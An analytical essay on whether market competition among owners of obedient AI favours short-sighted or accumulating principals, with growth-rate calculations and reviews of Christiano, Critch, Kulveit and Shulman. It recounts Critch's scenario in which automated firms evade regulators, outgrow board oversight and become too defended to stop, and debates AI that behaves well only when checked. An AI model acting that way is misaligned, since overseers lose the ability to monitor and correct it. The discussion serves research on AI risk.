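# Whether competition favours short-sighted owners in an economy of obedient AI

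## What the claim says and where it came from

Most research on the dangers of advanced AI concerns systems that don't do what people intend. A smaller body of work supposes that developers solve this problem and every AI system does what its owner asks, and argues that competition would still produce a world few people wanted. In this account, owners who use their AI to pursue quick, measurable returns gain money, customers or military strength. Owners with longer-term aims fall behind, and a growing share of the world's resources serves short-sighted instructions. An opposing view is that patient owners save and reinvest more, so competition should favour them.

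A *principal* is the person, firm or state whose instructions an AI system carries out. An *obedient* AI tries to do what its principal wants. Researchers also call such a system *intent-aligned*, and they call a system that pursues something else *misaligned*. An AI that faithfully serves a careless or greedy owner still counts as obedient.

### Two firms with the same AI

Suppose two firms sell exercise apps and run them on copies of the same AI, each of which obeys its firm's board. One board asks for the highest possible profit this quarter, so its AI sends constant notifications and makes the subscription take eleven clicks to cancel. The other board asks for its customers' long-run wellbeing. Its AI tells a man with a sore knee to stop running for a month, and he lets his subscription lapse.

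Suppose also that the quarterly firm earns more, though it might not, since the man with the knee may recommend the honest app to his friends. It spends the extra money on advertising, the wellbeing firm shrinks or closes, and most customers end up with an app that follows the quarterly board's instruction, although no director on either board has changed their mind. This is *selection*, which is change in a population because some members grow, survive or are copied more than others, whatever anyone intends. The directors of the wellbeing firm might instead look at the sales figures and rewrite their instruction. This would be *adaptation*, in which existing principals change their own behaviour under pressure or reward.

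Selection and adaptation could produce the same market totals, but they run at different speeds and respond to different remedies. Selection is slow if the gap in growth between firms is small. Adaptation can happen in one board meeting, without any firm failing. Directors who adapted may still hold their old aim and return to it once the pressure eases, which a bankrupt firm cannot do. Much of what people call short-termism in the use of AI is adaptation. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, argues that companies reward managers for cost cuts that are immediate and easy to count, so managers neglect the skills their organisations will need later.

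### The premises

The selection version has the same form as the argument for evolution by natural selection. It needs four premises.

1. Principals differ. Some direct their AI toward near or measurable results and others toward distant or hard-to-measure ones.
2. The difference affects growth or survival, and it does so in favour of near or measurable results.
3. The trait persists. A principal that gives short-sighted instructions keeps giving them as it grows, and so do its successors and imitators.
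4. Nothing offsets the advantage. No law, tax, treaty or customer loyalty cancels it, and neither does any strength peculiar to patient owners.

Each of these premises can fail while the others hold. The premise about persistence fails, for example, when a founder chases quarterly profit for twenty years and then gives the fortune to malaria research. An advantage can also be real but so small that it would take centuries to matter.

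Adaptation, unlike selection, doesn't require lasting differences between principals. They can all start with the same long view and all abandon it under persistent pressure. The two mechanisms therefore need different evidence. Firms could still become short-sighted by adaptation even if large ones rarely die, and showing that managers give in to quarterly targets does not establish selection.

### Measurable goals

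The AI version of the argument draws a good deal on *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano starts by observing that trial and error works on any goal people can measure easily over a short period. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick signal shows whether the help has worked. Similarly, lowering the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime.

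Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap because it is trial and error on an enormous scale. People would build proxies for what they care about and patch them when they failed, until the patching became too complicated for human judgement. Police forces, for example, would eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures.

The essay mentions competition only briefly. Christiano wrote that states that put on the brakes "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", but gave no estimate of how rapidly. He was also describing what happens if people *fail* to solve intent alignment. So although the essay supplies the idea that measurable goals crowd out intended ones, its AI systems are not obedient.

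### The production web

Two years later, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focused on competition. Critch calls a process agent-agnostic if it tends to happen no matter who carries out its steps, much as a group walking to a restaurant gets there whoever is in front. The main example is a story about a "production web" of automated companies.

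The scenario starts with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies turn it into management assistants, and managers find that the assistants can direct staff themselves and even settle some conflicts. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions begin to fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes extends to the chief executive's job. The most automated companies strike deals faster, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they eventually need nothing from companies outside this group. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with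 generous retirement packages.

Customers get goods so cheap and plentiful that nobody can bring an antitrust case, which would require showing harm to consumers. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to stop them. The companies keep producing until they have used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

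In another version, the banks automate to keep the business, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline in importance. Critch told both versions to show that the ending does not depend on such details. But the details do matter for judging the claim, because a bank that loses its customers to an automated rival has been selected against, while a bank that automates to keep them has adapted.

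### Whether the story needs misaligned AI

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, objected in the comments on the post. She thought the management assistants had failed in the ordinary way, by not being aligned with their owners. She added that owners with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate.

Christiano agreed with her and went through the story asking what an aligned company would do at each point. It too would automate, join the web of trades and produce at close to full efficiency. But it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, and if oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories. He also quoted Critch's description of the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training had shaped to yield productive business practices. He read this as an outright statement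 that the firms were misaligned.

Critch's reply moved the decisive step from the AI to the board. In this account, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the directors, who correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so to keep up with rivals the directors tell the AI to go ahead without them. It may even warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to proceed anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

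Christiano disagreed. He saw two clear cases of misalignment in an AI that keeps its board content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants, and an AI that behaves well only when somebody can check. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This applies to companies only if small gaps multiply and nobody corrects them, which is the point in dispute. Another commenter guessed that the two were picturing different check-ins. If one team can do the check-in in a couple of days, a board that skips it is skipping a small task with a nearly aligned system. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the system was badly misaligned to begin with.

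Christiano and Kosoy have the stronger argument about the story as published. It is hard to see how companies whose AI tries to do what shareholders want could use up the shareholders' oxygen. Critch's reply saves part of the story, since the boards' choices are realistic enough, but the AI still drifts between board meetings.

Later in the same exchange, Critch described a cleaner case. Two cultures, A and B, both hope to preserve human values, and both have transformative AI. A subculture forms within A that puts efficient business ahead of those values, but so subtly that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it. The subculture makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. B's leaders respond by letting a similar subculture grow in B. The members of the subculture no longer share the wider aim, but, as Critch put it, their technology is aligned with them.

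This version leaves out AI misalignment, and it is the one that depends on the four premises. Every AI does what its principal wants. The world changes because some principals gain resources, as A's subculture did, or because others change what they ask for or allow, as B's leaders did. The likely ending is also less extreme than in the production web. Owners who want breathable air will tell their AI to protect it, but things the winners did not think to ask for or did not care about will be lost.

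Christiano still wanted to know why the subculture would win, when people who care about human flourishing can also invest for later influence. His savings-rate calculation suggested that pure accumulators gain very slowly, and the researcher Carl Shulman expected a handful of great powers, with honest AI advisers, to step in before a catastrophe. Critch answered that people who want influence will often find it easiest to copy or invest in the subculture, and that groups with uniform values coordinate better. Christiano asked for a concrete example of such coordination and doubted there was one, because an American widget maker that gives its methods to Chinese firms will do worse than one that charges for them. Christiano and Critch never settled why short-sighted or single-minded principals would be ahead in the first place.

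Assuming that AI is obedient also excludes some recent economics that sounds close to the claim. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Measurability Gap", in which an unverified AI agent completes the measurable task but violates the unmeasured intent. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an AI agent splits its owner's computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task, and market prices partly restrain the diversion. Both papers study AI that departs from its owner's wishes, whereas the question here is what owners want when their AI obeys them.

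### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known version of these arguments is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. Once machines do the work more competitively, institutions can grow without people flourishing. Decision-makers at every level then come under pressure to reduce human involvement. Some adapt to the pressure, and selection eventually replaces those who resist with others who do not.

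In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the trait that spreads is willingness to do without humans. This differs from short-sightedness, because a very patient owner might automate just as fast. Evidence for the paper's argument therefore supports the claim about time horizons only where keeping people involved is itself one of the distant or hard-to-measure goals.

David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that evolutionary pressure by default favours "locust-like beings" that grow for growth's sake, and that solving alignment would not remove the problem. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. But he considers it most likely that disempowerment will get partway and then alignment will fail after all, so that figure does not measure the obedient-AI case. He also conceded that he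 could not conclusively explain why human owners would fail to keep even a small share of the machine economy's income.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. It argues that aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than the people it replaces, and could increase their effective control. It includes a guess that such risks are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

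The restatement closest to the question of time horizons is about governments. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) describes states whose attention follows public outrage. In its account, each crisis drains money and expert staff from prevention, and officials stop reasoning about long-run consequences because nothing in their institutions rewards it. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* presents the paper as an extension of Kulveit's work.

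The premise that nothing offsets the drift has drawn the most direct criticism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk, so in their account society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and expects serious social conflict well before any quiet loss of control. The forum essay raises nearly the opposite worry, that public understanding may already have declined too far for people to recognise the problem and coordinate a response.

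Jedlička is right that the opposition is missing, but he does not estimate its strength, and its effect also depends on whether it constrains every firm or only some. If protests persuade one exercise-app firm to drop its notifications, that firm bears a cost that its rival does not. A law that binds both firms removes the quarterly firm's advantage.

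## Separating time horizon, measurable goals and accumulation

The quarterly board in the exercise-app example combines three traits. It looks only three months ahead, so its *time horizon* is short. It aims at profit, which is a *measurable goal* because anyone can check it easily and soon. It spends its extra earnings on advertising. This is *accumulation*, which means using returns to gain more resources instead of consuming the returns or giving them away.

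The outcome in the story depends mostly on accumulation. If the owners had taken the extra profit as dividends and spent it on themselves, the firm would have had no more money for advertising than before, and the wellbeing firm might have kept its customers.

Writers on the subject often fail to separate these traits. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote about goals "easily measured over short time periods", which combines measurability and time horizon in one phrase. Critch went further in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He first described the likely winners as entities whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more, then later in the same comment called them "fairly myopic/nihilistic power-maximizing entities". But an organisation that gathers resources for fifty years without spending them is not obviously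 myopic.

### Eight combinations

All three traits are matters of degree. Treating each as either present or absent gives eight kinds of principal, and examples of all eight are easy to think of.

| Time horizon | Goal | Returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Measurable | Reinvests | A start-up that puts all its revenue into advertising to hit next month's user target |
| Short | Measurable | Takes out | An owner who sells a company's machinery and pockets the cash |
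| Short | Hard to measure | Reinvests | A chief executive who keeps buying rival firms in order to feel important during a three-year term |
| Short | Hard to measure | Takes out | A hospice that spends this year's donations on the comfort of this year's patients |
| Long | Measurable | Reinvests | A pension fund that builds up assets to pay a known bill in 2070 |
| Long | Measurable | Takes out | A town that spends its surplus each year on raising a sea wall to a set height by 2080 |
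| Long | Hard to measure | Reinvests | A university endowment that grows for the sake of "the advancement of learning" |
| Long | Hard to measure | Takes out | A foundation that spends its whole fortune within ten years on preventing nuclear war |

The hospice and the asset-stripper both have short horizons, and neither is likely to own much of the world a century from now. The endowment might, even though its purpose is extremely distant and vague.

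Whether a group is accumulating sometimes depends on which resource people are competing for. A church that pays for missionaries loses money but gains members, so it is accumulating if the competition is for followers. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, gives religious and ideological recruitment as a fairly clear case in which groups accept losses now for gains much later.

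### The trait that competition acts on

An owner's wealth grows at a rate of roughly *s* × *r* + *n*, where *s* is the fraction of returns it reinvests, *r* is the rate of return on its wealth, and *n* is new money from outside as a fraction of its wealth. Suppose two owners both earn 8% a year and neither attracts outside money. One reinvests three quarters of its returns, so its wealth grows at 6%, while the other reinvests half and its wealth grows at 4%. The first owner's share of their combined wealth rises every year, regardless of what either plans to do with the money.

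Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory to describe the same process for whole groups:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

In the replicator equation, the share *x*ᵢ of group *i* rises when its growth rate *f*ᵢ is above the population average *f̄* and falls when it is below. The equation has no term for how far ahead a group looks or how easy its goals are to check, so those traits affect selection only if they change the group's growth rate.

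A short horizon usually lowers accumulation, because an owner who cares only about the next two years has little reason to reinvest for the next twenty. Economists have proved versions of this result under strict conditions. An exception arises when neglecting the future raises returns for a while. A factory owner who stops repairing the roof has more cash this year, and if the owner uses it to buy out a careful competitor before the roof leaks, they end up with both factories. This requires an owner who has a short horizon but still accumulates, and a prize the owner can seize before the neglect causes losses.

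Measurability can raise *r*, because trial and error works better on measurable goals, as Christiano described. It can also raise *n*, if investors prefer to fund results they can see. A measurable goal that does neither gives no competitive advantage. For example, someone who collects pebbles can weigh each one precisely, but doing so doesn't make them richer.

Obedient AI removes part of the disadvantage of having a hard-to-measure goal. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue a goal at all, which may be greater for hard-to-measure goals, from disadvantages that come from the content of the goal. If AI is obedient, developers have already dealt with the first difficulty. But an AI that sincerely tries to make voters wiser would still learn slowly, because its results take years to appear, and its owner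 would still have trouble showing them to a donor.

Accumulation can itself be hard to measure. Christiano's list of goals that are easy and hard to measure contrasts increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's effective control over resources. If a firm reports record asset values but its managers stop answering to the owners, the owners have gained wealth on paper and lost effective control.

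### The deferral argument

If competition rewards accumulation, a far-sighted principal can accumulate now and pursue its own aims later. Suppose it and a short-sighted rival start with equal wealth and equally capable AIs. The far-sighted principal can tell its AI to do whatever the rival's AI does to gain resources. Money, land and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so it can hold them without yet deciding how to spend them. The two principals behave alike until the far-sighted one starts spending on its own aims, such as building hospitals.

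This lay behind Christiano's question to Critch about investing for later influence. He had set out the general idea two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), which supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". The name comes from proofs that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage.

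In Carlsmith's version, a utilitarian competes with an AI that wants only paperclips. They fight or bargain in the same way and differ only in what they do with the resources at the end.

The argument also shows why it is a mistake to infer an owner's horizon from the behaviour of the owner's AI. Readers of Christiano's post had trouble working out what he meant by an AI that serves "short-term preferences". One listed six senses of "short" and "long", including how far into the future a preference extends, how much the person has reflected on it, and whether a person could understand the reasons for the AI's plan. Christiano's example was the instruction "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI with that instruction would keep seeking resources even if its owner were planning for great-grandchildren.

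Deferral alone gives only a tie. Christiano made a stronger argument in 2013, which Crawford quotes: "What natural selection selects for is patience." On this view, the short-sighted consume more of what they earn, so the patient overtake them.

Crawford answers that some patient people are fanatics. In one run of his model, well-meaning patient people start at 1% of the population, fanatics at 0.2%, and short-sighted people make up the rest, with growth rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1 respectively. The well-meaning group's share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford finds it implausible that one fanatical group would keep such a lead forever, but he also doesn't expect well-meaning people always to grow faster than every fanatical group. This is a good objection to the view that patience will make the future go well, but it doesn't support the claim that short-sighted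 owners win, because the fanatics are patient too.

### Goals that cannot wait

Deferring spending works badly for the hospice because its patients will die before any investment matures. It has to spend now and grow more slowly. A principal that cares about people alive today is partly in the same position. Christiano replied to Critch that this spending would be small, because a culture with transformative AI could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life using a small fraction of its initial resources. This is plausible if AI makes the economy grow very fast, but less plausible for a charity competing in an ordinary economy.

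Irreversible harm is a harder case. Someone who wants to save an old forest can't build up wealth while loggers clear it, because money can't restore the forest afterwards. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on alignment, raised a related objection in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, arguing that flexible influence is worth much less when time is critical. Christiano had suggested that caring less about the long term might cause humans a one-time loss of influence without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still forfeit much of the future's value. If far-sighted owners' share of the world's resources falls from half to a quarter in an early rush and then holds steady, they have still lost half their share, even though selection has stopped.

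Sometimes the rival's strategy itself causes the harm that a far-sighted owner wants to avoid. Suppose two farms draw water from the same aquifer, and a new pesticide would raise yields, but each farm that uses it has a 5% chance of permanently poisoning the water. One farmer's lease ends in two years, and the other wants to leave her grandchildren land with clean water. She can buy the pesticide too, but if the risks are independent, that raises the chance of a poisoned aquifer from 5% to nearly 10%. So she may well refuse, and her neighbour will have better harvests. Here a short horizon does give an advantage, because the short-sighted farmer ignores harm that comes after he has gone.

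Crawford argues that such hesitation is general, because far-sighted people of good will give more weight to how many others their actions affect and are more aware that they may be wrong about the consequences and about their own values. They hold back from drastic action, he says, while short-sighted people can reshape institutions for their own benefit without caring how they affect the distant future. His example is Donald Trump's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement. Crawford is right that a short-sighted decision can do lasting damage, but it supports the selection claim only if it also leaves short-sighted principals with a larger share of resources.

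Carlsmith lists further strategies that some principals would refuse to copy, such as lying, stealing or exploiting people. Some principals may also have frail human beings to protect when their rivals do not. These handicaps come from scruples and attachments, which people with short horizons can also have and a far-sighted fanatic may lack.

### Values that change during the wait

A founder who plans to make a fortune and then fund malaria research has to spend twenty years thinking mostly about the fortune. By then he may enjoy winning for its own sake, and his company will have hired hundreds of people who joined to make money. Carlsmith describes this as instrumental values turning into final ones. He thinks selection may favour this change, because a principal that wants resources for their own sake never reaches the point of giving them away.

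He calls the extreme case "locust-like", as Duvenaud does, and imagines such a civilisation burning up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A civilisation that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even paperclips, would not do that, so it can't simply copy the locusts. He doesn't know whether the physics of space travel would make such waste an advantage. A more familiar case is a trawler owner who empties one fishing ground to pay for the race to the next, though such owners usually have some other use for the money.

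Even without locusts, an owner's share falls when it eventually spends. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson warns that people who put their present values ahead of growth must accept becoming a declining fraction of the future. A foundation that has just spent its money curing malaria may not mind its smaller share, because it got what it wanted.

If patient accumulation works as well as the deferral argument implies, it is odd that so few groups do it. Hanson observes that financial returns have long been well above the rate of economic growth, so a group with a long view could have bought influence over the future cheaply. He considers three explanations. Genes may still set people's time preferences, and because a child carries only half of a parent's genes, benefits one generation later count for roughly half as much. People may be so bad at long-term planning that groups learned not to trust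 such plans. Or cultures may not yet have found a good general way to make such plans, and in particular may not trust any group to hold assets for them. Hanson leans toward the last explanation. As evidence that large, slow plans go badly, he cites projects costing over a billion dollars, which take up about 8% of world production and usually cost more than they are worth.

If Hanson is right that unreliable agents have been the main obstacle to deferral, an obedient AI could remove much of that obstacle by managing a fund for a century without stealing from it. But obedience does not preserve the fund's original purpose, because a faithful AI will carry out new wishes if the founder changes his mind or his heirs begin giving the instructions.

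### Investing in the organisations that seek power

In the story of cultures A and B, Critch answered the deferral argument by saying that members of B who want influence will often find it easiest to invest in A's subculture or copy it. Either choice gives organisations that want power control of more of the world's resources. These organisations also have reason to convince B that they will never take over, even though they eventually will.

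Christiano accepted that the subculture has an advantage once copying it is the best way to gain influence. So Critch's mechanism can widen a lead only after something else has created it.

Whether it widens the lead depends on who controls the money. An investor who buys a tenth of a ruthless company is entitled to a tenth of its dividends and can spend them on schools. Deferral works as long as the dividends arrive. It fails if the managers keep the earnings and the shareholders can't make them pay out, or if, by the time the investor spends the money, the company has changed the world in ways that schools can't repair.

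Wei Dai gives his own case as a counterexample to strategy-stealing. He declined a chance to invest in the AI developer Anthropic, and he asks how anyone is supposed to copy a strategy they consider unethical. Another forum user put the return he missed at about 350 times the investment. Wei Dai does not regret the decision, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he could fund without doing more harm than good. That difficulty is a further problem for deferral, which assumes that the principal can later turn money into what it wants.

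An investor who put money into AI companies has answered similar criticism by saying that AI would not have come much more slowly without that money, but granted that the criticism is fair if the choice is seen as a policy shared by people who reason alike. Critch's reply relies on the same point. A single far-sighted investor probably makes little difference to a company that can raise its money elsewhere, and does better by buying the shares. If most far-sighted investors reason this way, they may supply much of the capital for an industry that they would all prefer to restrain.

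Those investors would gain from an agreement to hold back. Carlsmith insists on separating situations like this, in which every party would prefer a different outcome, from contests with locust-like rivals, who like the outcome they are getting and have no reason to sign an agreement. Treaties and laws that all sides want can end the first kind of race. He thinks that dealing with locusts would require others to prevent such principals from arising or growing too strong, and he finds that degree of control frightening in itself.

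Critch has found a real weakness in deferral, since people who gather power through an organisation can lose control of it. But the organisation that escapes their control wins by accumulating and keeping what it accumulates, and it could have a time horizon of a hundred years.

### A checklist for arguments that change traits

An argument that competition favours short-sighted owners may really be about measurable goals or accumulation. These checks help to find the step where the argument shifts from time horizon to one of those other traits.

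1. Look at what the winner does with its gains. If it spends them on expansion, the argument relies on accumulation and should explain why a short-sighted owner would reinvest.
2. Replace the short-sighted owner with a patient one who uses the same methods. If the patient owner would win too, the short horizon has done nothing.
3. Check whose horizon is short. An AI told to maximise this quarter's profit may belong to someone with plans for the next century.
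4. Where the argument relies on measurable goals, find the extra money. It should come from higher returns or from outside funders, and the argument should say which.
5. Separate damage from growth. A short-sighted decision can harm the distant future and still leave the person who made it with a smaller share of it.
6. Where patient owners refuse to copy a winning strategy, find out why. The farmer refuses the pesticide because she looks further ahead than her neighbour, but an owner who refuses to lie has a handicap that would be there at any horizon.

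## Calculating how fast a disadvantage compounds

Of the two owners who each earned 8%, one reinvested enough to grow at 6% a year and the other grew at 4%. If this gap of 2 percentage points lasts, the ratio between their fortunes changes exponentially:

*R*₁(*t*) / *R*₂(*t*) = [*R*₁(0) / *R*₂(0)] × exp[(*g*₁ − *g*₂) × *t*]

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two principals' resources, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are their growth rates, and *t* is the number of years. The ratio of their resources changes at a rate that depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so it changes as fast at 30% and 28% as at 6% and 4%. The ratio of the slower principal's resources to the faster one's halves every 0.69 ÷ (*g*₁ − *g*₂) years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. This takes about 35 years with a gap of 2 percentage points and about 3.5 years with a gap of 20 points.

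Halving the ratio does not always halve the share. If the two owners start level, the slower one still holds a third of their combined wealth after 35 years, and takes about 55 years to fall from a half to a quarter. The slower principal's share is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / [*x*₀ + (1 − *x*₀) × exp(*D* × *t*)]

where *x*₀ is its starting share and *D* is the gap. For a principal that starts with a tiny part of the world's resources, share and ratio fall at practically the same rate.

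| Gap (percentage points a year) | Time for the ratio to halve | Share after 50 years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2,300 years | 49.6% |
| 0.5 | 139 years | 44% |
| 2 | 35 years | 27% |
| 5 | 14 years | 8% |
| 20 | 3.5 years | 0.005% |

A large head start delays the point at which a faster-growing rival catches up. In the argument over the production web, Carl Shulman pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year. He thought a few such powers could pay heavily for restraint and still stay ahead of smaller actors. A rival one fortieth their size would need about 184 years to catch up if it grew 2 percentage points a year faster than they did, but only about 18 years if it grew 20 points faster.

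### Christiano's savings example

In the same exchange, Christiano wrote that if the average savings rate is 99% and one person saves only 95%, that person's share of the world would roughly halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. He did not say what these were percentages of, and the size of the fall depends on that.

Economists normally define the saving rate as a fraction of income. Suppose the growth rate of wealth is proportional to that fraction. If the economy as a whole saves 99%, the wealth of someone who saves 95% grows at 95/99 of the economy's rate. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this person's wealth has grown by 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,900-fold, so their share of the total has fallen by 31%. Their share would halve only once the economy had grown 28-million-fold.

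The percentages could instead be fractions of everything a person owns at the end of each period. If resources double in each period before anyone consumes, the economy grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per period and the 95% saver's wealth by 2 × 0.95 = 1.90. The economy takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold, and in that time the saver's share falls to (95/99)^13.5 ≈ 57% of its starting value, a loss of 43%.

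Shorter periods make the loss far worse, because the saver gives up 5% of the whole fortune more often for the same amount of growth.

| What people save 99% or 95% of | Growth per period before consumption | Share lost by the 95% saver |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Any rate | 31% |
| All resources | 100% | 43% |
| All resources | 75% | 50% |
| All resources | 10% | 99% |

The gap between a 95% saver and a 99% saver depends on whether the saving rate applies to income or to total wealth. Suppose each starts with $100 and earns 10%. If the rate applies to income, the 95% saver consumes 50 cents of the $10 return and ends the year with $109.50, against $109.90 for the 99% saver. If it applies to total wealth, the 95% saver consumes 5% of $110, which is $5.50, and ends with $104.50, against $108.90. The gap in annual growth is 0.4 percentage points in the first case and 4.4 in the second.

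Christiano's "about half" is therefore somewhat too pessimistic if he meant ordinary savings rates, and his conclusion that pure accumulators win "very, very slowly" holds. At 3% growth, a 10,000-fold expansion takes about 310 years, though it would take less if AI made growth faster. But the effect of a small savings gap depends on whether the gap is a fraction of income or of wealth, and over what period it is measured.

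### The cost of keeping humane values

In the income version, if a principal's growth rate is lower than the economy's by a fraction *ε*, then after the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the principal keeps a fraction *G*^(−*ε*) of its original share. In Christiano's example, *ε* is 4/99. He believed that preserving human values would reduce growth by much less than this, relying on an essay by Shulman about the most extreme contest imaginable.

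Shulman pictures two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes, but a Eudaimonian probe must also carry instructions to switch to producing welfare once there is nowhere left to colonise. Since every probe already needs a great deal of navigational and technical data, Shulman supposes that these instructions add perhaps a billionth to the storage. Fuel, shielding and machinery weigh much more than the storage, so the whole probe might travel a trillionth slower. By the time the Locusts had gone ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the difference a stray meteorite could make.

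Even a disadvantage of one trillionth would be fatal in an endless race, because the faster probes would eventually enclose the slower ones. Shulman answers that probes can reach only a limited number of galaxies because the universe is expanding, so selection has limited time to work. He also expects error-correcting codes to protect the probes' instructions from mutations like those in living things.

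The billionth and the trillionth are illustrations, not engineering estimates. Hanson, commenting on the essay, agreed that a patient civilisation could do this but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it. Another reader objected that colonists might have to use all their resources to defend what they had taken, leaving nothing for welfare. Shulman thought interstellar distances would make defence manageable.

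The essay gives a good reason to think that a humane goal costs its owner almost nothing as long as the owner delays spending on it, but the hospice can't delay its spending.

### Taxes and war

In an economy growing at 3% a year, the growth rates of Christiano's savers' wealth differ by about 0.12 percentage points. He observed that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers. In his example, taxing the investment income of only the 99% savers at about 4% would close the gap.

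The tax rate has to be higher for the high savers. If everyone loses the same fraction of investment income, both groups' wealth grows more slowly, but the high savers still pull ahead. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel make a similar point about a flat consumption tax whose revenue the state divides equally among everyone. If larger fortunes earn higher returns, ownership would still end up completely concentrated. Preventing this requires a tax that takes a larger proportion from larger fortunes.

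Owners can also move their money to countries with lower taxes. Christiano guessed that Critch was imagining low-tax countries outcompeting others, and thought this would happen even more slowly than the savings gap compounds. In a case Trammell works out, an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% and the investor puts all new money into the lower-tax country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's money as the other after about a decade. This shift is much faster than the compounding of Christiano's savings gap, so a tax that offsets the gap may not last unless countries coordinate.

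War moves wealth even faster. If a war destroyed a tenth of the high savers' wealth and left the low savers untouched, it would undo about 87 years of a 0.12-point lead. Christiano gave no figures for how often such losses occur. War also doesn't reliably favour the low savers, since a bloc that has saved more can buy more weapons. Christiano listed war between high-saving and low-saving blocs among the ways competition could do harm.

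There is some historical evidence that other forces can outweigh a savings gap for a long time. The rich have tended to save more than the poor, yet the richest people's share of wealth fell for most of the twentieth century and rose only from the 1980s, according to figures from the economist Thomas Piketty reproduced by the Chicago Fed. Piketty attributes the interruptions to shocks such as large wars and heirs who squander their fortunes. Trammell puts more weight on falling returns. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less and each worker becomes more valuable, so interest rates fall and wages rise. On this account, the gap in growth rates shrinks as the savers get ahead, so it can't safely be extrapolated over centuries. Trammell expects this correction to fail once machines can fully replace workers.

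### Small advantages early on

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he disputed the size of the advantage early in the spread of advanced AI, when several groups are competing without agreed rules. In his story of cultures A and B, each advantage is too small to trigger regulation, but "when integrated over time they are not 'tiny'."

The formula partly supports him, because the size of the loss depends on the gap in growth rates multiplied by how long it lasts. If two rivals start with equal resources and one grows 5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, the other's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to 38%. With a 20-point advantage for five years, it falls to 27%. The slower rival does not regain its lost share if the two then grow at the same rate.

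But an advantage small enough to escape notice is usually too small to matter quickly. A 2-point gap might well go unnoticed, but it gives regulators decades to respond. A 20-point gap leaves them only a few years, but they would have trouble missing it. Critch's case is most plausible at perhaps 5 or 10 points, where leaders can see that a rival is growing faster but can't agree why. He gave no estimate that would place his story in that range.

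### Estimating the gap for a real case

The best comparison is between two principals that differ only in the trait, but such pairs are hard to find among companies. An investment fund can come close, because its managers can calculate what it would have earned without a particular rule.

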